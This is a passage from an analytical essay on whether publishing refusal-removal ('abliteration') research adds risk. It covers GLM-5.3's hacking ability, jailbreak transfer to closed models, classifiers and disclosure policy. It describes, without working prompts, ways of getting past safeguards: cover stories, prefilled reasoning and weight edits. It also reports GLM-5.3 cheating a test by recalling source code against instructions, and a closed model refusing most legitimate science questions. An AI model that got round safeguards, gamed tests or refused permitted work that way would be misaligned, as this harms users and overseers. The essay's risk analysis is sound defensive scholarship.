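| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores for knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Seven of the 15 changes were increases, so most of the movement is probably noise. Of all the models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had scores outside the original model's 99 percent confidence interval.

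TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell every time. The benchmark's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Yang and colleagues had seen the same drop after fine-tuning. The edited models may know as much as before but be more willing to go along with a false premise. That would matter to ordinary users who want correct answers but would hardly hinder someone writing malware.

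On HarmBench, the edit worked much less well on Llama 2 when the model ran with its developer's default safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain this, and they suggest that Llama 2 may respond differently to such instructions. The instructions offer little protection in practice, because anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out.

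Deliberate fine-tuning had done about as little damage as the edit, so someone who could use either would have ended up with a similarly capable model. The edit may have had more of an advantage over jailbreak prompts, which can make a model's answers worse, according to research that Arditi and colleagues cite.

None of these tests measured skill at causing harm, and none involved a long task. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that a chat model's coherence is hard to measure and that each of their metrics is flawed. A small loss on short questions can also become a large one on a long task. If, hypothetically, an edit lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 99 to 98 percent, hardly anyone would notice on a single question. But over 100 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the chance of finishing would fall from 37 to 13 percent. Agents correct some of their mistakes,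 so the real effect would be smaller, but a multiple-choice exam can't measure how much smaller.

### Removing refusals from a much larger model

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since removed the refusals from a far larger model, GLM-5.3, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, and the startup Abliteration began selling a modified version of it at the end of August. The model has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article about its launch. That is about ten times as many as the largest model in the 2024 study.

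In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. The edited model refused between 2 and 12 percent and did no worse on science questions. The edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in this work would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200.

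This is far more than the $5 of 2024. The model's size explains only part of the difference, since a tenfold increase in parameters would not alone make the job hundreds of times more expensive. The estimate for an experienced team suggests that much of the rest was trial and error. If so, a publication that passed on all of that team's experience would save a newcomer about $3,200 in computing and some weeks of skilled work. That might matter to a hobbyist but not to a criminal group planning a large theft. One would also need the cost of fine-tuning the refusals out of a model this large to know whether the edit is still the cheaper method.

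Most people would not have to pay either sum because, as Vonk notes, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. Running one is harder than getting one, because the model needs data-centre hardware. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. But people can rent such machines or pay a service that already runs the model.

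The result on science questions suggests that the edited copy still works, but it is weaker evidence about hacking. Models learn most of their scientific knowledge in pre-training, while GLM-5.3's hacking skill owes much to later training, the stage in which developers also teach refusal. Z.ai made the model entirely by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had it practise security tasks in controlled environments. An edit to behaviour learned at that stage could, in principle, damage the hacking skill while leaving the scientific knowledge intact. Anthropic's edited copy went along with a simulated attack in all 50 trials, but this measures willingness, not competence. Running the same hacking tasks on the original and the edited copy would test directly whether the edit reduced that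 skill.

The way Z.ai built GLM-5.3 also weakens the 2024 argument that an attacker could simply use the base model. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks against hardened software, Z.ai reported a rise from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. The newer model had no new pre-training, so a base model would have none of that gain.

### From chat assistants to hacking agents

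The no-new-risk argument relied partly on the limits of 2024 models. Arditi and colleagues themselves expected that the harm could grow dramatically if models became able to act on their own.

The method was not specific to the models of its time, and people would go on using it, so an assessment limited to "today's language models" covered too short a period. A fair assessment would have to include every later model the method works on, for as long as developers keep training refusal in a similar way. The paper is not responsible for all of that risk, because several groups were close to the same discovery.

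Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by a fairly steady margin. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Similarly, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the model's hacking ability on a par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it. The capabilities of the best closed models will therefore probably be available in downloadable models within a year.

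In the spring of 2026, the best closed models became good enough at writing exploits to worry their developers. An exploit is a working program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Such flaws are common, but turning one into an exploit usually takes an expert. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a step change because it could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic did not release the model generally but gave access to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

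Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners got access first. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

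### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's two main tests. In the first, each model tried to build complete exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the second, which had 100 tasks based on open-source programs, the models tried to gain full control over what the program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

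Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the tests don't show which model is better. The comparison with the older models is more important. If GLM-5.2 had its successor's 4 percent success rate, it would have had less than a 2 percent chance of failing all 100 tasks.

Anthropic's researchers also tested the models on more realistic tasks. One researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and chained them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

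Other organisations have tested the model too, and their results look inconsistent at first.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 12% (50 of 410) | Claude Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
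| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once | Its best result for an open-weight model |

The same model's scores on ExploitBench ranged from 12 to 61 percent. Vonk explains that Anthropic counted only complete exploits and looked at every attempt, whereas CAISI gave credit for partial progress and took the best of three tries. CAISI's method comes closer to what an attacker with time to spare could achieve, though an unfinished exploit is of little use to an attacker.

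Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic found it nearly equal to a model that Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. CAISI found it clearly weaker than the best American models available in September, about four months behind on a combined measure. The two findings are therefore roughly consistent. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released up to then. The research group Epoch AI places it a little further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

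Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheap, and does not release its own weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report also ends by asking governments to test the successors to GLM-5.3. These interests do not make the results wrong. Anyone with the hardware can download the model and repeat the work, including the removal of refusals, and CAISI, which has no product to sell, agrees that the model was the strongest of its kind. Anthropic's interests are more likely to affect the choice of comparison and the report's wording. A reader who learns that GLM-5.3 nearly equals a model once considered too dangerous to release may not realise that closed models had improved further by then.

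Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest another reason for caution. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it notice what had changed. It kept doing this in separate tests that expressly forbade it. Anthropic's Chrome test used known flaws in open-source software, so memory may have helped there as well. That would inflate the absolute scores more than it would skew the comparison with closed models, because Irregular has seen the same behaviour in those models. Memory of earlier exploits also can't explain how GLM-5.3 attacked unreported browser flaws, although that was only one session.

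Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the jump Z.ai had measured on ExploitBench.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat, because American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. The argument was reasonable in August, but by the end of September Anthropic had recorded 50 complete exploits by GLM-5.3, so Kimi K3's result had turned out to be a poor guide to what GLM-5.3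 could do.

### What is left for an attack to remove

The more capable a model is, the more dangerous each additional person with an uncensored version becomes. But a method for removing refusals gives more people access to that capability only if the original model's refusals were stopping them, and GLM-5.3's refusals stopped few people who made an effort to get around them.

Anthropic tried three ways around the model's safeguards, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. A false cover story worked in 64 percent of trials, supplying the start of the model's reasoning worked in 92 percent, and editing the weights worked every time. Only the weight editing involves the kind of method that Arditi and colleagues published. Irregular used the official, unmodified version of the model, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

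That seems inconsistent with the original model's refusal of more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. The model probably refused people who openly stated a harmful purpose and helped those who gave a respectable one. A criminal skilled enough to use an exploit could presumably make up a respectable purpose. The edit is still of some use, because the user no longer has to get past a refusal at every stage of a long task.

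Fasano and colleagues write that these techniques did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk's account shows that Claude refused when the researchers tried the cover story, but that the other two techniques are impossible through Anthropic's service, which does not let customers write the model's reasoning or access its weights. The difference in results therefore reflects closed access as much as how well each company trained its model to refuse.

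A rough formula combines the two effects. The harm added by publishing a removal method is the number of people who can misuse a model only because the method was published, multiplied by the extra harm each of them does. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | People who gain access | Extra harm per person | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, and 100 people need the method | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
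| Capable model, and 100 people need the method | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Capable model, but 92 of the 100 can get past its refusals anyway | 8 | $10,000 | $80,000 |

In this example, poor safeguards cut the added harm by 92 percent, but it is still eight times as high as for the weak model. The added harm rises whenever capability grows by a larger factor than the number of people who need the method shrinks.

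Probably few people needed the published removal method for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's 92 percent is a share of trials run by specialists, not of criminals, and some would-be attackers would not know the techniques. But those who couldn't persuade the model to comply could often have downloaded a modified copy soon after the release. The method would have made a difference only to people who could do neither, or who needed a modified copy in the first days.

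The middle row is more worrying for researchers who publish such methods. It describes a capable open-weight model whose developer has trained it to refuse well, so that cover stories fail and most people would need an edited copy. A removal method would then undo something of real value. This gives the no-new-risk argument an awkward property: it is strongest for models whose developers did the least to protect them, and it weakens as developers improve. (A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what any edit could unlock.)

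Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. But their experiment suggests that, for people who can edit a model or wait for someone else's edited copy, the decision to publish the weights mattered far more than the quality of the refusals. If a team can edit the refusals away for a few thousand dollars, better refusals of the same kind would have delayed determined attackers only briefly. Z.ai took two weeks to test and harden the model, and Vonk observes that whatever it added in that time proved removable. Better refusals would still have deterred casual users and helped on Z.ai's own service, where customers cannot edit the model.

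### Whether attackers have used it

All of the results so far come from tests. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the alarm by saying that, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

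The observation counts against the most alarming forecasts. If building exploits had been the main obstacle for criminals, a model that can do it for about $20 should have produced a wave of attacks that people would notice even without knowing which model was behind it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, suggests why the wave might not come at once. Criminal hacking depends on an economy of people who sell access to networks, move money and trade tools. No single task is the main limit on it, and a better exploit builder leaves the other work to be done. Saxe does not find this reassuring, because agents that criminals run privately could help with many of those tasks, with one person managing a team of agents through each stage of a break-in.

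The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence about smaller effects. Victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote the code that hit them, let alone which model. Some of the best-known cases of hacking with AI, including a spying campaign that Saxe mentions, came to light because Anthropic found people misusing Claude and published reports about it. Nobody keeps records of misuse when a model runs on an attacker's own machine. A count of public cases will therefore make closed models look more misused than open ones, even if the reverse is true. A month is also a short time for an investigation, and many intrusions go unnoticed for longer.

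The findings from Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute came out several weeks after Lambert's reply. They strengthen the evidence that GLM-5.3 can carry out attacks, but they concern test environments and do not contradict Lambert.

Even if no attacker admits to using a particular model, better evidence could come from the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it, which security companies already track. GLM-5.3 did well at building exploits for known flaws, so this interval should shorten if criminals are using it or similar models. A drop soon after the release of a capable open-weight model, especially among attackers who had not previously written their own exploits, would suggest that the release contributed. Separating the effect of the release from that of the removal methods would require model files recovered from the attackers.

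Some commentators consider the spread of such models inevitable, but delaying it can still be worthwhile. A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and predicts that everyone will eventually have a model at the level of Mythos on their desk. It argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems instead of on guardrails and export bans. The short gap between closed and open models supports the prediction, and if it is right, one more way to remove refusals makes little difference in the long run. Even so, defenders found those 10,000 vulnerabilities during the months when few others had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit the ones that had already been fixed.

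## Whether findings from open models help attack closed ones

The claim that people could already remove a model's refusals is true of open-weight models but mostly false of closed ones, because outsiders can change a closed model's weights only through a fine-tuning service, if at all. If research on open models also helps people attack closed ones, the claim doesn't justify that part of the risk.

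The baseline also differs, because a new method should be compared with fine-tuning for an open model and with the jailbreak prompts people already find by trial and error for a closed one. A publication adds risk for closed models if it leads to better prompts or leads to them sooner. The ethics statement by Arditi and colleagues covers only open models. That scope is right for an edit to the weights, but their paper also explains how refusal works, and the explanation may hold for closed models.

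### What can carry over

A weight edit is useless against a closed model unless the attacker has stolen its weights. A thief could try every published removal method on them, but the methods might not work, since Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or for the best proprietary ones.

Attack prompts developed on an open model can also work on closed ones. An attacker can refine a prompt on a downloaded model and send the closed service only the finished version, so the service's developer never sees the failed attempts that might have exposed the attacker.

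A new prompt and a new edit to a model have nearly opposite effects. The prompt adds very little to what people can do with an open model, but prompting is usually the only way to get past a closed model's refusals.

| Finding from an open model | Effect on open models | Effect on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the weights | Removes refusals permanently | None, unless somebody steals the weights |
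| A prompt that gets past refusals | Little, since users can edit the model | Possibly large, if the prompt transfers and the other safeguards miss it |
| An explanation of how refusal works | Makes edits easier to design | May help attackers write prompts or help the developer train better refusals |

The last row is the hardest to assess, and the 2024 paper fits there if it fits any row. Besides editing models, Arditi and colleagues examined why adding a particular string of nonsense text to a harmful request stopped a small Qwen model from refusing. The refusal direction was strong when the model processed harmful requests, both alone and with random text of the same length added. With the effective string, it fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. So a prompt and a weight edit may work by suppressing the same internal signal. But Arditi and colleagues studied only one model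 and one string, and a partial explanation of an existing jailbreak does not by itself provide a new one for Claude.

### Prompts, relatives and ancestors

The best-known evidence that prompts can transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that prompts developed on small open models also worked on closed ones. They reported success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1 percent on Claude.

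"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that the GPT models may have been so vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models used to develop the attack, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the attack succeeded 66 percent of the time against PaLM 2, which has no known connection to Vicuna. The low success rate against Claude could mean that Claude had less in common with the open models, or that Anthropic had trained or protected it better. All of these systems are now several generations old, so the percentages are not estimates of today's risk.

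A year later, however, Arditi and colleagues described the transfer of prompts from open-weight to closed models as "unclear", citing a 2024 study by Meade and colleagues. They mentioned this when comparing their method with other jailbreaks, but it would have been more useful in their ethics statement.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tried to explain why transfer is so uneven. It compared 20 open-weight models from three families and found that the more similar two models are internally, the more weaknesses they tend to share. The team measured similarity by comparing which harmless prompts each model represents as alike, so the measure doesn't depend on refusals. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at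 least 14 billion parameters. Making one model more similar to another increased the weaknesses they shared, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

Only a closed model's developer can take this measurement, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models (gpt-oss and Gemma) alongside their closed ones, and it would be useful to know how closely each company's open and closed models resemble each other before it releases another open-weight model.

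Private models are most clearly related to public ones when companies build them by fine-tuning a public model. A business might fine-tune a Llama model for customer service, for example, and keep the result to itself. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attack prompts developed on a public model transferred significantly better to fine-tuned versions of that model than prompts developed on unrelated models did. They point out that products not yet deployed could also have the weakness, and they propose a defence.

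Someone who wants instructions for a crime has no reason to attack the customer-service product, because the model it was fine-tuned from is public and its refusals are easy to remove. An attacker would target the product for what it can access or do, such as reading customer records or issuing refunds. Tan and colleagues' test counts harmful answers, so it shows that the weakness survives fine-tuning but does not measure how much damage an attacker could do with it.

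An open model can also be related to a closed one because its developer trained it on the closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it were true, GLM-5.2 might share weaknesses with both closed models, as Vicuna may have with ChatGPT.

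Recent evidence on closed models is more reassuring. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters transferred least to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, more to Google's Gemini models, and most to several open models. Among the open models, model family was a poor predictor of transfer. Average transfer rates ranged from 36 to 57 percent for five other models of the same Qwen generation and from 24 to 50 percent for four Llama models. The ranking doesn't show whether a closed model's low rate is due to better refusals, little similarity to Qwen, or a filter that caught the prompt.

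### How well current closed models hold up

Closed models vary widely in how hard they are to break. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. That is not much more than Lermen and colleagues spent on fine-tuning Llama 2 in 2023, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself make a model expensive to misuse.

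A version of the no-new-risk argument does apply to the two models that were easy to break, since attackers hardly need help from research on open models. It does not apply to the two that resisted attack, so a transferable prompt would do the most harm to the developers who have protected their models best.

Newer models have replaced all four. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often jailbreak attempts succeed, includes two of the latest models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 percent of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts involving biological weapons succeeded 6.2 percent of the time on Gemini.

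These figures measure how strong the safeguards are, not whether weaknesses carry over from open models. Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break models. To isolate the contribution of open models, a tester would need to compare the success of two equally skilled groups against the closed service, with only one group allowed to practise on an open model first. Evidence that anyone has used the refusal direction to break a closed frontier model is hard to find.

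Comparisons between open and closed models need similar care. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. To imitate what a motivated person could do, the company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. This is a fair way to compare what the public can get out of each model, but a closed model could score better because of the service around it, even if its own refusals were just as fragile.

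### Refusals as one layer of several

The usual reply to worries about transfer is that an attacker must do more than get past a closed model's refusals, because the developer can also disrupt misuse and control access, as AISI notes.

In its 2026 account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes cybersecurity classifiers that work alongside access controls, safety training and after-the-fact monitoring. The classifiers sort requests into four groups. They should always block requests such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits, until Anthropic has a better way to tell who is asking. They allow some lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and should allow ordinary tasks such as fixing known flaws. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless,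 and this margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A finding about the refusal direction concerns only the model's own refusals, but it can still matter when a system has other layers of defense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of harmful prompts get past the refusals and a classifier misses 5 percent of those, so 0.5 percent get through both. If a publication helped attackers defeat the refusals every time, 5 percent would get through. The classifier would still keep the total low, but it would be ten times higher than before.

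The example also assumes that the classifier catches every kind of prompt equally well. Classifiers are AI systems too, and may miss some of the same prompts as the model. If the classifier missed half of the prompts that get past the refusals, 5 percent would get through even if nothing new were published.

Monitoring and account bans instead limit how many times someone can try. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Gray Swan's two figures for chemical weapons, with an invented number of attempts.

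| Chance per attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 7% | 51% |
| 5.7% | 25% | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again, so the last column is probably too high. But the same refusals clearly give much more protection if the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests than if the user can carry on. An attacker can open another account, so access controls matter too. Practising on an open model weakens this protection, because the developer can't count the failed attempts made there.

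Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on safeguarded Claude models, but this is weak evidence about transfer from open models to closed ones. An outsider could try only the false cover story on both, and that is an ordinary persuasion trick that people can invent without studying a model's internals.

These layers burden legitimate users. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the testing company Vals AI's questions about biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. It had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. If published attacks lead developers to widen their safety margins further, biologists and security analysts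 will have more of their legitimate work refused, and some will move to open models that have no such filters.

### How much a broken closed model adds

The premise that open-weight models' safeguards can already be removed has limited relevance to closed models. If an uncensored open-weight model can do a task equally well, a closed model's refusal to do it protects very little. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its rules. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find, but it considers it beneficial for the model to find the rest, because defenders need to fix them.

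Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works in the same way. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, but if the first score is zero, the jailbreak rates 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December of that year, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. The same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

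Attacks that transfer from open models to closed ones are dangerous mostly because of what closed models can do that open ones can't yet. For hacking, AISI estimated that two open-weight models released in 2026 trailed closed models by four to seven months. During those months, a closed model's safeguards may be all that prevents attackers from using its new abilities, so being able to remove refusals from older open models does not justify weakening those safeguards.

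### Publishing a result that concerns both kinds of model

A team with such a result should assess open and closed models separately, since the answers may differ. For open models, it can compare its method with fine-tuning and with the uncensored copies already online. For closed models, it needs to find out whether the result transfers and, if so, how many of the resulting attacks the other safeguards block.

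Developers of closed models are the best people to test this, because they can look inside their own models and try the attack with each safeguard switched on or off. Zou and colleagues set a good precedent by sharing their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

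Warning developers before publishing an attack makes more sense for closed models than for released weights, because the developer of a closed model can patch its service for every user at once. But a patch may stop only the reported prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about fixing that weakness, because researchers had studied similar attacks on image-recognition systems for years and the best defences were slow, made the systems less accurate and usually covered only a narrow kind of attack.

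Private notice can't reach everyone, either, because a weakness in a popular public model may affect hundreds of products built on it, and nobody has a list of the companies that make them. The team would do better to publish a warning that names the public model and includes a defence if one exists, but leaves out the prompts that work.

Leaving out working prompts does relatively little harm to science, because other researchers can check most claims about transfer using overall success rates and privately shared data. Anthropic's scale supports leaving them out, since it gives a jailbreak that is already public the maximum score for how easily attackers can obtain it, and gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Withholding an explanation of how refusal works would do much more harm. Outsiders can study the internals only of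 models whose weights they have, so a rule against publishing anything that might also apply to closed models would stop most independent research on refusal. Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping their products' weaknesses quiet, so they shouldn't have the power to delay a paper indefinitely.

Under such a policy, Arditi and colleagues could probably still have published in 2024. Their edit could not be used against a closed service, and their analysis of the nonsense string explained a known attack without providing a new one. They would have needed to add a sentence or two about closed models to the ethics statement, and perhaps to ask a developer whether the same direction existed in its closed model.

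A technique that works on the best closed models and that no developer can fix soon would be a harder case. Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating for such a jailbreak. Secrecy would be most valuable then, but a deadline based on the time needed for a fix would never arrive. A team could instead agree to wait until an uncensored open-weight model can do what the technique would unlock, because secrecy would protect much less after that. At the pace open-weight models have recently improved at hacking, the wait would be several months.

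## What defenders gained, and safeguards built to survive removal

Publishing an attack can be worthwhile even if it adds some risk. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their findings made clear "how defenseless current open-source chat models are", and hoped to contribute to the debate about releasing them responsibly. That hope counts in favour of publication only if the paper led someone to build a better safeguard or make a better decision about a release.

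### Who acted on the warning

The paper's influence is clearest in defences against abliteration. Researchers have proposed at least four, all of which depend on the discovery of the refusal direction. The benefit is partly circular, because these defences are most useful when people know how to abliterate a model. But several groups were close to the same discovery in 2024, so developers would probably have needed these defences anyway.

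Research on durable safeguards, which are designed to survive deliberate modification of the weights, grew mostly out of concern about malicious fine-tuning rather than out of the refusal-direction paper. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen such safeguards. Twelve date from 2025 or later, so the field did grow after the refusal-direction paper. But all fifteen are meant to stop malicious fine-tuning, which researchers had demonstrated in 2023, and the oldest safeguard dates from that year.

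OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss give a similar impression. The study that describes them cites the 2023 fine-tuning work by Yang and colleagues but not the refusal-direction paper. It does list three uncensored models already in circulation, including an abliterated version of a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have learned more from hobbyists' uploads than from the paper's warning. A reference list is weak evidence of what people discussed inside a company, but this one is consistent with Nanda's own doubt that greater awareness changed much.

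### Testing the model an attacker could make

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that expects attackers to remove its refusals. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that malicious parties could modify the model and concludes that a rigorous assessment has to test the changes they could feasibly make.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker will modify the released version. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, they trained it to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good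 training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The biology tests compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse. On four tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It generally scored higher than the other open models, though often only slightly. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

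For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss with extra training only to o3, which it never beat. Every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The extra training barely helped, partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the original model in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

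The team did not give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This bias supports the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little danger. It also means the models already online were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest.

OpenAI's argument, like the 2024 argument for publishing the refusal direction, is that other people can already get something nearly as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning could allow a series of releases to push open models to a dangerous level without any single large step, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In 2025 the absolute risk also looked fairly low, at least for hacking. A year later GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, and the same kind of test would have been much less reassuring.

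### Refusals that are harder to isolate

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on one narrow signal, a developer could try to spread that signal out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that the signal is narrow because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic. They trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then give an ethical reason for refusing. The training set had 4,289 of these longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples to keep the models useful. They then abliterated both the standard and retrained versions and gave each 550 harmful questions.

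| Model | Standard version: refusals before and after abliteration | Long-refusal version: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
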